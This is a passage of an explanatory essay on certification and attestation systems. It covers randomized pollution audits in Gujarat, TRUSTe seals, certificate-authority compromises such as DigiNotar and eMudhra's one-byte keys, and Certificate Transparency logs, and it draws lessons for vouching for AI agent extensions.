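3. They had engineering colleges repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant.
4. In the second year, they paid the more accurate auditors up to 52,500 rupees and the least accurate 35,000.

Under the old arrangement, 29% of the audits wrongly reported a reading as within the legal limit. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that these auditors found 7% of plants over the limit for particles in the air, while the repeat measurements found 59%.

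The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked in both groups at the same time reported more truthfully at the plants under the new rules. This suggests that the incentives changed the auditors' behaviour and that the improvement didn't come only from hiring more honest firms.

Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. Duflo and colleagues think the plants cut pollution because they expected the regulator to receive accurate reports.

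The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. They argue that each part supports the others. If plants still chose their auditors, for example, an auditor with a reputation for leniency would keep attracting customers even if someone rechecked the work. If nobody rechecked it, a plant could bribe an auditor from the pool. They also found some evidence, though not from the randomized comparison, that the accuracy bonus helped by itself.

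Mongabay India reports that Gujarat later changed its audit scheme in response to the findings. In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) published national rules that adopt random assignment but leave fees to later guidelines. The rules also mention audits for which a company chooses the auditor itself, so it isn't clear how widely random assignment will apply.

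### TRUSTe's privacy seals

Paid certification can also attract the wrong applicants. TRUSTe let websites display a privacy seal if they met its requirements and paid a fee of up to $7,999 a year. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) examined whether sites with the seal deserved more trust than sites without it.

He examined about half a million popular websites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested sites automatically. Its software entered a new email address in each form it found and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and looked for spyware.

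| Sites | Number tested | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

A seal should increase a visitor's confidence only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. About 0.38% of untrustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.17% of trustworthy ones. Economists call this adverse selection. An untrustworthy site has a lot to gain from looking respectable, and if the checks are weak, it can get the seal as easily as any other site.

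The difference remained when Edelman looked only at sites with forms or downloads, which suggests it didn't arise just because TRUSTe's customers ran complicated sites with more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests. He also found signs of weak enforcement. TRUSTe had revoked two seals in ten years, and none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 had led it to require a change.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of these findings. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. TRUSTe also had narrower aims than SiteAdvisor. A site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. Edelman, who used SiteAdvisor's measurements, sat on the company's advisory board.

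The study therefore shows that visitors were wrong to take TRUSTe's seal as a general sign of honesty, much like those who trusted a site because of its padlock. It doesn't show that TRUSTe's certificates were false.

BBBOnLine, which belonged to a network of business associations, also charged applicants but examined them more closely. Its sites did better in the simple comparison, so charging applicants may not have ruined its standards, though the sample was too small to rule out chance. But the stricter checks kept the programme small. It had issued only 631 privacy seals, had a backlog of applications, and later closed to new applicants.

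### Fear of expulsion and DigiCert's legal threat

Browser makers can put a careless website CA out of business, a threat TRUSTe did not face. In 2013, Asghari and colleagues thought the threat of reputational damage was probably a CA's strongest incentive, since a CA that loses its place in the root stores almost inevitably goes bankrupt. They doubted that this worried the market leaders much. Browsers have since distrusted Symantec and Entrust, so being large offers less protection than it seemed to then.

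The threat can make a CA act against its own customers' wishes. In July 2024 DigiCert, one of the largest CAs, had to revoke many certificates because it had checked domains incorrectly. Several customers took legal action to prevent this, and one obtained a temporary court order. DigiCert missed the deadline but still revoked all the certificates by 3 August.

Others help browser makers find problems. CAs report their mistakes in Mozilla's public tracker, Bugzilla, where anyone, including their competitors, can question them. Tim Callan, chief compliance officer of the rival CA Sectigo, repeatedly asked DigiCert about the court order. On 11 November a law firm acting for DigiCert wrote to Sectigo, accused Callan of making false and misleading statements, and threatened legal action if they continued.

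The letter became public in February 2025, when Sectigo's general counsel attached it to Holland's *DigiCert*, a report on the tracker. Sectigo said that Callan had asked questions and given opinions in good faith, and that a critic with less money might have stopped asking. DigiCert replied that it wanted to keep competitors from abusing the tracker. It pointed out that 18 of Callan's 24 comments during the period were about DigiCert, and that Sectigo had acquired Entrust's customers after commenting regularly on Entrust's failures.

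DigiCert wasn't alone in suspecting Sectigo's motives. In *Proposal to Close Delayed Revocation Incidents* (2025), an online discussion from the same month, one participant objected to keeping reports open "just to make a CA look bad for Sectigo".

Mozilla wrote that discouraging people from taking part was "deeply damaging", but it also reminded everyone to be respectful. Chrome's root programme team called intimidation unacceptable. DigiCert at first defended the letter, then said it regretted sending it. It later disclosed that its lawyers had gone ahead despite objections from standards and compliance colleagues. DigiCert promised to handle such disputes in the tracker and to disclose any legal steps related to an open incident. It also appointed an ombudsman team, which an outside expert later joined. One regular commenter, taking part as an individual, said these promises didn't remove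 the risk of being sued.

I think Sectigo had the better argument, even if it also hoped to win DigiCert's customers. Competition, which is supposed to make CAs careless, here gave one CA a reason to examine another's mistakes closely. A CA falsely accused in a public tracker can also answer there fairly easily, as DigiCert eventually acknowledged.

### Let's Encrypt's free certificates

Let's Encrypt charges website owners nothing and relies on sponsors and donors, so it doesn't lose a fee when it refuses a certificate. *How to bring HTTPS to the masses* (Aertsen, 2016), a thesis on Let's Encrypt's first year, attributes the slow spread of encryption partly to poor economic incentives.

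It can afford to do this because software does the whole check. A charity that reviewed how everyone's skills behave would have to spend much more on each approval. Attackers can also fool free checks, as they did in the country-domain attacks of September 2026.

### Who would pay for checks on extensions

Platform owners depend less on publishers' fees than CAs do. Anthropic, for example, lists connectors for free. It also chooses which ones to consider for its Verified label, so a dishonest developer can't apply for the label as a website could for TRUSTe's seal. Microsoft's Publisher Attestation is closer to TRUSTe's approach because it relies on what developers say about themselves.

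A platform owner has another reason to be lenient, since a large catalogue makes its agent more attractive. It also has no equivalent of a root programme above it. If it reviews extensions poorly, users can do little except leave the platform, which may be inconvenient enough that few do.

Scanner vendors have better incentives when they sell to the companies they protect, because the buyer suffers if the scanner fails. These vendors are more likely to exaggerate the danger than to hide it. When a registry chooses the scanner, it might prefer one that flags few of its listings, though I know of no evidence that any registry has chosen one for that reason. Buyers also have trouble judging quality, and Adversa, which published a comparison of scanners, is itself a competitor. But anyone can run a scanner again on the same files, so its results are much easier to check than an audit's.

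Independent certifiers face the problem most directly. If clients accept several certifiers on equal terms, an attacker needs to get past only the most lenient one, as with CAs. Metere's proposal to limit what each certifier may vouch for would reduce the damage but wouldn't make a lenient certifier stricter. AIUC-1 helps by separating the auditor from the body that issues the certificate, but if companies can choose their own auditor, they can still look for an easy one.

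The Gujarat experiment suggests a better arrangement, in which a client maker collects fees in a pool, assigns certifiers at random, and has a second certifier repeat some of the examinations. Repeating them would be easier than in Gujarat, because a skill's folder stays the same while a factory's emissions vary from day to day. But the results would be harder to compare than smoke measurements, because two competent reviewers can disagree about whether a skill is dangerous.

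The client maker could get around this by secretly including extensions with known faults among those the certifier reviews, as Trail of Bits did when it tested scanners with malicious skills. A certifier that kept missing them would lose work or be paid less.

This would cost money. The Gujarat researchers paid nearly twice the usual price for an audit, and the client maker would probably have to pay to have free skills examined. But it could start with its own directory, without the other platforms' agreement. It should also let outsiders publish their own tests of the certifiers, and it should reject any certifier that threatens to sue them for doing so.

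## What happens when a certifier is compromised

Random assignment and repeat examinations can keep a certifier honest, but they don't help much if somebody steals its signing key or takes over an employee's account. The attacker can then approve anything, and the approvals look the same as real ones. This has happened to certificate authorities several times, in different ways.

### Comodo and DigiNotar, 2011

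Comodo, which became Sectigo in 2018, let some of its resellers check applicants and order certificates on its behalf. On 15 March 2011 an attacker got into the account of a reseller in southern Europe, created a new user and ordered nine certificates for domain names belonging to Google, Yahoo, Skype, Microsoft and Mozilla. One was for Mozilla's add-ons site and could have helped someone deliver malicious browser extensions. A person who claimed responsibility said the reseller's password was stored in a program on the reseller's server.

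Comodo noticed within hours, revoked the nine certificates and told the browser makers, which blocked the certificates in updates over the next eight days. Comodo saw only one of them in use, on a server in Iran. The company remained in the root stores.

DigiNotar did much worse. Fox-IT, the Dutch security company that investigated, found that an intruder entered DigiNotar's web servers on 17 June 2011 and began issuing certificates on 10 July. All the servers that issued certificates belonged to one Windows network, and one weak administrator password gave access to all of them. The servers had no antivirus software, and DigiNotar kept its logs where the intruder could edit them.

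DigiNotar found some of the false certificates on 19 July during a routine check. It revoked those, assumed it had found them all, and didn't warn the browser makers. But it had missed one that covered all of Google's sites. In late August a Gmail user in Iran asked on a Google forum why Chrome was showing a warning. Chrome had a built-in list of the CAs that could vouch for Google's sites, and DigiNotar wasn't on it. Users of other browsers saw no warning. DigiNotar revoked the certificate on 29 August, 50 days after issuing it.

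The harm was unusually easy to measure because browsers that received the false Google certificate often checked with DigiNotar's server whether it was still valid, and the server recorded those requests. Fox-IT counted requests from about 300,000 internet addresses in August, the great majority in Iran. Whoever was intercepting those connections could have read the users' email and collected their passwords.

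Fox-IT found 531 false certificates but couldn't be sure the list was complete, because the intruder had tampered with the logs. Browser makers had blocked the known false certificates in the Comodo case, but that wouldn't have been enough to protect users this time, so they removed DigiNotar's root certificates. The Dutch government, which used DigiNotar for its own websites, took over the company's operations in early September. DigiNotar went bankrupt later that month.

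The two cases began within months of each other, and both involved false certificates for Google. I think they ended so differently mainly because Comodo knew what the attacker had taken and told the browser makers at once.

### DigiCert's support desk, April 2026

*DigiCert Misissuance via Support-Channel Compromise (Mozilla Bug 2033170)* (NewMaxx, 2026) summarizes DigiCert's own incident report on an attack that began in a customer support chat. On 2 April 2026, someone posing as a customer sent the support team a ZIP file that supposedly held a screenshot but contained a program. DigiCert's security software blocked four attempts, but the fifth infected a support analyst's computer.

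DigiCert found the infection the next day, contained it and concluded that the incident was over. But the attacker had also infected a second analyst's computer, which didn't have the security software. From there the attacker could open an internal portal where support staff viewed customers' orders. The portal displayed the codes that customers needed to collect their code-signing certificates, and anyone with the code for an approved order could collect the certificate.

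DigiCert checked real companies properly but then gave their certificates to an attacker. From 5 April, outsiders reported that malware was carrying valid DigiCert signatures. DigiCert at first treated these as ordinary reports of abuse and didn't reopen its investigation until 14 April. It attributed 27 certificates to the attacker, 11 of which outsiders had already linked to malware. It revoked all 27 and another 33 whose codes the attacker might have seen. Each certificate was revoked within 24 hours of DigiCert identifying it.

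The malware belonged to the Zhong Stealer family. The signatures may have helped it spread, because some security software is less likely to flag signed programs. DigiCert's report doesn't establish how many people ran it.

Attackers can get valid signatures without compromising a CA. *Certified Malware* (Kim, Kwon and Dumitraş, 2017) examined 325 malicious Windows programs that carried signatures. In 136, the signature was malformed, often because someone had copied it from a legitimate program. The other 189 had valid signatures made with 111 certificates. Most of these certificates belonged to real software companies whose private keys had probably been stolen. CAs had issued others to impostors or shell companies. CAs had revoked only 27 of the 111 when the paper was published.

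The researchers selected programs likely to be useful for studying abuse, so their figures don't measure how much malware is signed. The figures do suggest that publishers' keys were a bigger weakness than the CAs' own checks. The researchers also copied honest signatures onto known malware, which made the signatures invalid, and found that this alone let the malware evade some antivirus products. A client for agent extensions would have to verify that each signature is valid, not just present.

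If someone stole a publisher's signing key, an attestation tied only to the publisher would cover anything the thief signed with it. Tying each attestation to an exact release would limit the damage, because the attestor would have to approve the thief's new release separately.

### eMudhra's one-byte keys

eMudhra is an Indian company that sells digital signatures and certificates. In October 2026 its customers and the browser makers learned that eight of its intermediate keys, which sign the certificates of websites and software publishers, had been easy to work out since the day it made them.

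Helme (2026), in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, explains the mathematics. A private key of the type eMudhra used is a whole number, *d*. The public key is a point on a curve, which anyone can calculate by starting from a standard point *G* and adding it to itself:

public key = *d* × *G*

Recovering *d* from the public key is impractical if *d* is a random 384-bit number, because there are roughly 10^115 possibilities. eMudhra's eight values of *d* were 4, 56, 66, 115, 155, 156, 230 and 237. Each fits in a single byte, so an attacker could calculate 1 × *G*, 2 × *G*, 3 × *G* and so on, and find the right one within 255 tries. Helme recovered all eight on a laptop in less than a second.

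The certificates otherwise looked normal. Four times *G* is a valid point on the curve, so software that checked only the format would have found nothing wrong.

Six of the keys were for website certificates and two were for code signing. Anyone who recovered a website key could have forged a certificate for any domain, and anyone who recovered a code-signing key could have signed malware under any publisher's name. Sectigo had also signed all eight public keys in May 2025 with one of its own roots. CAs do this so that software that doesn't yet trust a newer CA will still accept its certificates. As a result, removing eMudhra's root wasn't enough to protect a program that trusted Sectigo's.

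eMudhra created the keys on 30 April 2025, according to webindia123's *eMudhra appoints KPMG to review digital certificate security incident* (2026), in which the company's co-founder blames human error and a faulty script. Krčmář, in *eMudhra zneplatnila dalších osm mezilehlých certifikátů*, gives more detail. eMudhra had written a Python script to move keys between hardware security modules, which are devices that store keys and are meant to keep them from leaving unprotected. A bug in the script cut each private key down to one byte.

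A researcher called Wayne reported the compromise on 17 October 2026, nearly 18 months later. As proof, he signed the message "We have a problem here" with each of the eight keys. Writing for Mozilla in *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*, Jackson says the report arrived at 20:06 UTC and Firefox had blocked the certificates by 22:59. The other dates come from *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), a website about the incident.

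| Company | When it blocked the eight intermediates | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 17 October | Chrome |
| Mozilla | 17 October | Firefox |
| Apple | 19 October | Apple devices |
| Microsoft | 20 October | Microsoft platforms |

On 20 October Mozilla also removed the eMudhra root behind these intermediates from the list of CAs it maintains for other software, and Google confirmed it would remove the root from Chrome. Many other programs needed their own updates because they don't check whether a certificate has been revoked.

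Nobody has shown that an attacker used the keys before October. The public logs contain no certificates issued under the six website intermediates, and the main browsers reject certificates that aren't in the logs. But a forged certificate aimed at other software would not have needed to be logged. Cloudflare's *4 real?* (2026) looked for attempts to exploit the keys afterwards. AiSeek's *Cloudflare logged about 22,000 TLS handshake attempts using eight weak eMudhra keys* (2026) gives Cloudflare's count for one week. That count measures connection attempts, not attackers, and some of the attempts may have been researchers' tests.

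### The warning in June 2025

Sectigo had noticed something wrong with these intermediates more than a year earlier. Every CA publishes signed lists of the certificates it has revoked. On 29 May 2025 eMudhra published such lists for six new intermediates, all with invalid signatures. The six named in Mozilla Bugzilla's *eMudhra* (2025) are the same website intermediates that turned out to have one-byte keys. The report didn't cover the two code-signing intermediates.

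Sectigo emailed eMudhra on 3 June, but a filter quarantined the message. After a second email, eMudhra investigated and explained that someone had signed the lists by hand using the wrong key configuration. It published corrected lists on 6 June, automated the process and promised to check every signature before publication. Mozilla invited further comments and closed the case in July.

The explanation was probably true but incomplete. A list's signature is valid only if it was made with the private key that matches the certificate. The certificates contained the weak public keys, so eMudhra must have signed the corrected lists with the one-byte keys. IANS's *MeitY launches probe into eMudhra certificate incident; CERT-In issues mitigation advisory* (2026) reports eMudhra's later statement that its system had created weak keys alongside the intended strong ones. The first lists may therefore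 have failed because eMudhra signed them with the strong keys, and its "correction" may have been to switch to the weak ones. Mozilla's tracker now links the two incidents, but that doesn't prove this is what happened.

If so, eMudhra had its best chance to find the flaw when it asked which key had signed the lists. It could also have asked why each intermediate had two different keys. The public discussion of the case covered how eMudhra signed lists and handled email, and nobody appears to have tested the keys.

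### What the audits covered

According to eMudhra, two independent audits missed the flaw (Greig, 2026, *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident*). This isn't very surprising, because auditors don't usually try to guess a CA's private keys.

CAs also hold key ceremonies, in which staff follow a written script to create important keys, sometimes with an auditor watching. Digital Age Strategies' *Independent Assurance Report* (2024) covers a ceremony on 8 February 2024 in which eMudhra created ten root keys. The auditor watched the whole procedure, tested the controls and concluded that eMudhra's account of it was fair. The report doesn't cover the intermediate keys that eMudhra made in April 2025, so the auditor didn't miss the flaw, but the report offers no assurance about those keys either.

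An auditor watching the ceremony in April 2025 might have seen everyone follow the script correctly, because the flaw was in the script. Checking the resulting keys would have been more useful. Sectigo could have run Helme's test before it signed the public keys, and any browser maker could have run it afterwards. The test would not catch every kind of weak key, but it takes almost no effort.

### eMudhra's exit

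eMudhra revoked the eight intermediates within 14 hours of learning about them, according to its chairman. On 22 October eMudhra (2026) announced that it would leave the global business of website certificates. Greig reports that this business brought in only 1% of the company's revenue. The chairman blamed the rising cost of compliance and "social media amplification".

On 30 October eMudhra appointed the accounting firm KPMG to review the incident. eMudhra chose its own reviewer, as CAs choose their own auditors, but it was also still answering questions in Mozilla's public tracker.

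In November eMudhra revoked eight more intermediates, for a total of 16. Krčmář explains that these used a different type of key, RSA, and that eMudhra hadn't found the keys to be weak. But the same script had moved them, passing sensitive parts through an ordinary computer's memory, so eMudhra couldn't prove that it had protected them throughout. Unlike the first six website intermediates, some of these eight had issued certificates to customers, who needed replacements. iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens* reports that Microsoft also withdrew its trust.

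The clean-up also affected legitimate websites. Mozilla Bugzilla's *eMudhra* (2026) lists two Indian government sites that users said failed to load. Indian officials said the effect on the country's websites was limited and temporary.

### The weakest-link calculation

MK writes in *How eMudhra became part of the internet's trust system* that eMudhra was one of roughly a hundred organizations that every major browser trusted. Most people had never heard of it, but its keys could have been used to sign a certificate for their bank's website.

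Suppose that agents' clients accept 50 attestors, that each has a 1% chance of being compromised in a given year, and that each can vouch for any extension. The chance that a particular attestor gets through the year safely is 0.99. If the attestors fail independently, the chance that all 50 do is 0.99^50, or about 60.5%. The chance of at least one compromise is therefore

1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39.5%

If each of a hundred certificate authorities (CAs) has an independent 1% chance of being compromised each year, the chance that at least one is compromised within ten years is more than 99%. The 1% is an assumption, and it may be too high for CAs. It implies about one compromise a year, and fewer serious ones than that have become public. But eMudhra's keys were exposed for nearly 18 months before anyone reported it, so there may be other compromises that nobody has found.

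A client could require two attestors to approve each extension. How well this protects the client when an attestor is compromised depends heavily on whether the client accepts any two attestors or names the two in advance.

| What an attacker must compromise | 5 attestors | 50 attestors | 100 attestors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 4.9% | 39.5% | 63.4% |
| Any two | 0.1% | 8.9% | 26.4% |
| Two named in advance | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |

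The figures for accepting any two attestors are somewhat too high because they count two compromises in the same year even if the first ended before the second began. Still, accepting any two of 100 attestors is riskier than accepting any one of five, so keeping the list short helps more than requiring a second signature from a long list.

Another option is to limit which extensions each attestor may approve. If each of the 50 could vouch for only its own fiftieth of the extensions, the chance that at least one attestor is compromised would still be 39.5%, but the risk to any given extension would be only 1%.

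The second signature adds much less protection if both attestors can fail for the same reason. Suppose a fifth of each attestor's 1% annual risk of failure comes from something they share, such as a hosting company or a signing program. The chance that two named attestors both fail in a year then rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 480, almost entirely because of the shared cause.

Weaknesses that certifiers share can be hard to see from outside. The certificates DigiCert revoked in April came from four intermediates with three brand names, DigiCert, GoGetSSL and Verokey, but the attacker reached them all through one support portal. A client that required signatures from two of those brands would have gained no protection. eMudhra's intermediates were signed by two separate companies, but software needed only one of the signatures, so Sectigo's signature gave attackers a second way to get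 their certificates trusted.

Requiring two approvals also costs more and delays honest publishers. If each attestor wrongly rejected 5% of honest extensions, and their mistakes were unrelated, nearly 10% would fail to get both approvals. It might make sense to require two only for extensions that can do serious damage, such as those that run commands or send money.

### Attestors' keys and reviewers' accounts

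An attestor for agent extensions would have many of the same weak points as a CA. Someone who stole its signing key could approve a malicious skill, and every client that accepted the attestor would treat the skill as safe. If the attestor couldn't determine what the thief had signed, clients might have to reject all its attestations, as browsers did with DigiNotar's certificates. The attestor should therefore log every signature on a separate system that an intruder in the signing system couldn't edit.

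Client makers can test a new attestor's public key for known weaknesses before accepting it, and test it again when researchers discover new weaknesses. They could also require separate keys for different kinds of extension, so that they can drop one key without dropping the rest.

Reviewers' accounts may be an easier target than keys. DigiCert's analysts opened a stranger's file as part of their job, and extension reviewers would open such files all day, some of them deliberately malicious. Reviewers need to open submissions on isolated machines that can't approve anything. NewMaxx recommends separating the right to view information from the power to act on it, and requiring two people for actions such as issuing a certificate. AI reviewers need similar limits, such as those Docker sets for its own.

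An attestor that lets partners do some of its reviews would also depend on the partners' security, as Comodo depended on its reseller's. It could limit how many approvals a partner can issue in a day and have its own staff check approvals for well-known publishers before releasing them.

### The Trivy compromise

Attackers can also compromise the tools that attestors use. Trivy is a free scanner from Aqua Security that looks for known vulnerabilities in software. Many projects run it through a GitHub action, a small program that GitHub's build service runs whenever a developer changes the code.

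Attackers first stole credentials from the Trivy project in late February 2026. Aqua replaced them, but not all at once, which seems to have let the attackers keep some access. On 19 March they changed nearly all of the action's version labels to point to malicious code. Projects that used those labels then ran code that searched the build system for passwords, access keys and other secrets. It also ran the real scanner, so the results looked normal. The malicious labels stayed up for about 12 hours.

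The stolen credentials helped the attackers reach other projects. Five days later, malicious versions of LiteLLM, a popular library for connecting programs to language models, appeared on PyPI. LiteLLM's maintainers traced the attack to their use of Trivy.

Projects that had pinned the action to an exact commit, as Docker's catalogue does with MCP servers, kept running the old code.

An attestor would be an especially valuable victim. If it ran such a scanner on the machine holding its signing key, the attackers could steal the key and approve extensions in its name. Several attestors that used the same scanner could lose their keys on the same day, and requiring two of them to agree would then give no protection.

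The attestor could instead scan on one machine and sign on another, which would receive only the extension's hash and the reviewers' decision. This would protect the key, but a compromised scanner could still report a malicious skill as clean. A second scanner from a different maker would help with that if it ran on a separate machine with separate credentials.

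## Whether public logs expose bad approvals

Investigators of the DigiNotar breach had to rely on records that the intruder could edit. Certificate Transparency logs provide a second set of records, which the certificate authority doesn't control. A log of approved extensions could work similarly, although a bad approval is harder to recognize than a false certificate.

### How a certificate gets into a log

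Li, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Certificate Transparency in the Wild*, describe the usual process:

1. The CA prepares a precertificate, which contains the same information as the planned certificate in a slightly different format.
2. The CA sends the precertificate to several logs. Google, CAs and other companies run these logs.
3. Each log replies with a signed certificate timestamp, which is a promise to add the entry within a fixed time, typically 24 hours.
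4. The CA puts the timestamps in the final certificate, signs it and gives it to the website.
5. When someone visits the website, the browser checks that the timestamps come from logs it accepts. Otherwise it rejects the certificate.
6. Monitors download the logs' new entries and search them for particular domain names. A domain owner can run a monitor or use a company that sends alerts.

A certificate can be logged even if the domain's owner didn't authorize it. An attacker who controls a CA can log a false certificate, and browsers will accept it until somebody notices and has it blocked.

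### Proving what a log contains

A log's operator could break its promise by leaving out an entry or deleting one later. To make this detectable, the log stores its entries in a Merkle tree, a structure built from hashes.

Suppose a log holds eight certificates, C1 to C8. It computes a hash of each one, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats this until only one hash, the root, is left. The log signs the root and publishes it. Changing any certificate would change the root.

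To prove that C3 is in the log, the operator supplies an inclusion proof made up of three hashes: the hash of C4, the one covering C1 and C2, and the one covering C5 to C8. The person checking computes the hash of C3 and combines it with these three in turn. If the result matches the signed root, C3 is in the log.

Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof. A log with 2^30 entries, or about 1.07 billion, needs 30 hashes. With the usual 32-byte hashes, the proof takes up

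30 × 32 = 960 bytes

A list of every entry's hash would take up about 34 gigabytes.

A consistency proof shows that a log has only added entries. Suppose someone saved the root when the log held only C1 to C4. The operator now supplies the hash covering C5 to C8. Combining it with the old root should produce the new root. If the operator had since altered or deleted C2, the result wouldn't match the new root.

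A dishonest log could still show different trees to different people, so auditors need to compare the roots they receive. *Certificate Transparency with Privacy* (2017) points out that auditors can prove cryptographically that a log has misbehaved, for example if it tried to delete an entry. Monitors can't prove cryptographically that a suspicious certificate is false.

### How browsers came to require logging

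Chrome began requiring logging for extended-validation certificates on 1 January 2015. According to DigiCert, Google extended the requirement to the other types in April 2018, and Apple began enforcing its own rules that year. *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms* (Keeler, 2025) announced Firefox's desktop requirement in February 2025, and Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q4* (2026) reports that Firefox for Android added the requirement in version 145. Until Firefox required logging, an unlogged certificate that Chrome rejected could still have fooled a Firefox user.

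The *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires two timestamps for certificates that last up to 180 days and three for longer ones. The timestamps must come from at least two log operators. *SoK* (2023), a survey of transparency logs, explains that using several logs makes it harder for a CA and a log operator to hide a certificate together. Chrome stops enforcing the rule if it hasn't received a new list of logs for 70 days, so people whose browsers miss these updates lose this protection.

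Strict enforcement can also block honest websites. *Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work* (2025) reports that 16 CAs made mistakes while moving to new logs, and some or all of the main browsers rejected the resulting certificates. If agents' clients required logging, similar mistakes could stop people from installing legitimate updates.

### The Google certificates found in 2015

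Chrome's first requirement exposed a serious mistake less than nine months after it took effect. On 14 September 2015, Symantec's Thawte brand issued a precertificate for google.com and www.google.com without Google's permission. Somogyi and Eijdenberg (2015), in *Improved Digital Certificate Security*, report that Google found it in the logs. Google blocked the precertificate's key in Chrome within four days. The precertificate came from an internal Symantec test and was valid for one day, and Google had no reason to think it had put users at risk.

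The logs were more useful for checking Symantec's account of what else it had done. Symantec disclosed 23 test certificates that it had issued without the domain owners' knowledge. Google then searched the logs and within minutes found several more questionable certificates. On 12 October, after another audit, Symantec disclosed 164 more certificates for 76 domains, and 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered. In response, Google required Symantec to log all its new certificates from June 2016.

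Without the logs, Google would have had much less reason to doubt the figure of 23. But the logs alone didn't reveal the full number, because in 2015 Chrome required logging only for extended-validation certificates.

### Fina's certificates for 1.1.1.1

Logging does little good if nobody reads the entries. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes twelve certificates that Fina, a Croatian CA, issued without Cloudflare's authorization between February 2024 and August 2025. They covered 1.1.1.1, the address of a Cloudflare service that millions of devices use to look up websites. Anyone who had one of the private keys and could intercept a user's traffic could have impersonated the service if the user's software trusted Fina.

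Fina revoked five of the certificates within about half an hour, but the other seven remained valid for between nine days and more than three months. All twelve were in the public logs, but the earliest public report in Cloudflare's timeline is a post on the forum Hacker News on 1 September 2025, more than 18 months after Fina issued the first certificate. Cloudflare misfiled two reports sent to its bug-reporting programme and began investigating only on 3 September, after a message on a public mailing list. According to *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025), three of the certificates were still valid that day.

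Cloudflare didn't notice, though it was better placed than most companies to do so because it runs logs and a monitor that alerts its customers to suspicious certificates. The monitor didn't send alerts about certificates for numerical addresses. It also produced more alerts than Cloudflare's staff could review, so the company hadn't turned on alerts for all its own domains.

Fina said the certificates were for internal testing, and Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused them. Chrome, Firefox, Android and Apple devices didn't trust Fina by default, but Microsoft's root store did. Cloudflare called the discovery lucky because most software that connects to services like 1.1.1.1 doesn't require logging. The certificates would have worked in any such software that trusted Fina, even if Fina had left them out of the logs.

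### How reliably monitors find certificates

Few domain owners can read the logs themselves. Li and colleagues calculated that doing so in 2018 meant processing about 28 gigabytes a day, even for the smallest useful set of logs. Most owners therefore rely on monitors run by others.

In *Certificate Transparency Revisited* (2024), Sun, Lin and colleagues tested six monitors for 52 days in early 2020. They searched each monitor for certificates covering nearly 4,000 domains and compared its results with the monitors' combined results. The last column shows how long it took for almost all the late certificates to appear.

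| Monitor | Certificates missing from at least one search | Certificates it never returned | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| crt.sh | 8.4% | 0% | 6 days |
| Google | 9.9% | 2.1% | 2 days |
| Censys | 21.4% | 0.3% | 15 days |
| SSLMate | 32.2% | 0% | 2 days |
| Entrust | 64.5% | 53.7% | 34 days |
| Facebook | 65.7% | 39.9% | 3–4 days |

The first column makes some monitors look worse than they were. Most of SSLMate's missing certificates came from searches that returned an error message, so users would have known to try again. Entrust's results were bad mainly because it returned at most 5,000 certificates per search.

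Entrust's search also treated uppercase and lowercase letters as different, although browsers don't, so an attacker could have hidden a false certificate from the domain's owner by using unusual capitals in the domain name.

Monitor operators have disputed some of this research. Kimura (2023), in *Reliability of Monitors*, asked an online forum about an earlier study that had found incomplete results. SSLMate's founder, Andrew Ayer, replied that the researchers had read only the first page of longer results and had counted certificates that browsers would reject. According to Ayer, they couldn't name any valid certificate that SSLMate had missed. The table partly supports him, since SSLMate eventually returned every certificate.

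The measurements are also several years old, and Google has since suspended its monitor. The results still suggest that domain owners should use more than one monitor, and that a false certificate may go unnoticed for days. Changes to the logs can cause new gaps in monitoring. DeBlasio (2025), in *Discussion*, explains that when Chrome began accepting logs in a new format, it still required a timestamp from a log in the older format, partly because some monitors couldn't yet read the new one.

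A monitor might also see a false certificate and fail to report it. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) analyses a version of CT with receipts, which would let a domain owner show that a monitor had failed to report a false certificate. Monitors could also use the receipts to check one another.

### What an empty log proved about eMudhra

No certificates from eMudhra's weak intermediates appeared in the public logs. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* concludes from this that nobody could have used the keys to attack browsers that require Certificate Transparency, such as Chrome, Edge, Firefox and Safari.

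To fool one of these browsers, a forged certificate would have needed timestamps from accepted logs, which would then have had to publish an entry for it. An attacker could have avoided publication only if logs run by at least two operators had failed to publish the entry as required, or if the browser had stopped enforcing the timestamp requirement. The logs are much better evidence than DigiNotar's investigators had, because eMudhra's attackers couldn't have erased entries from other companies' logs unnoticed.

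Other software, including many of the tools developers use to download code, had no such protection. The empty logs also don't rule out misuse of the two code-signing intermediates, because browsers' CT rules cover only website certificates.

To solve this problem, the software that relies on certificates has to reject unlogged ones, because someone with a stolen key could ignore a rule that only tells CAs to log them. Agents' clients would likewise have to reject unlogged approvals of extensions. The publisher could ship the inclusion proof with the extension, so the client wouldn't need to contact the log each time.

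### Sigstore and logs for agents' tools

Sigstore is an open-source project that provides a public log for software signatures. npm and PyPI both support it. A publisher logs in with an existing account, such as a GitHub account, and Sigstore's CA issues a certificate for a new key. The certificate is valid for about ten minutes. The publisher signs the release and then discards the key, so there is no long-lived key to steal. Sigstore's log, called Rekor, records the signature, the release's hash and the certificate.

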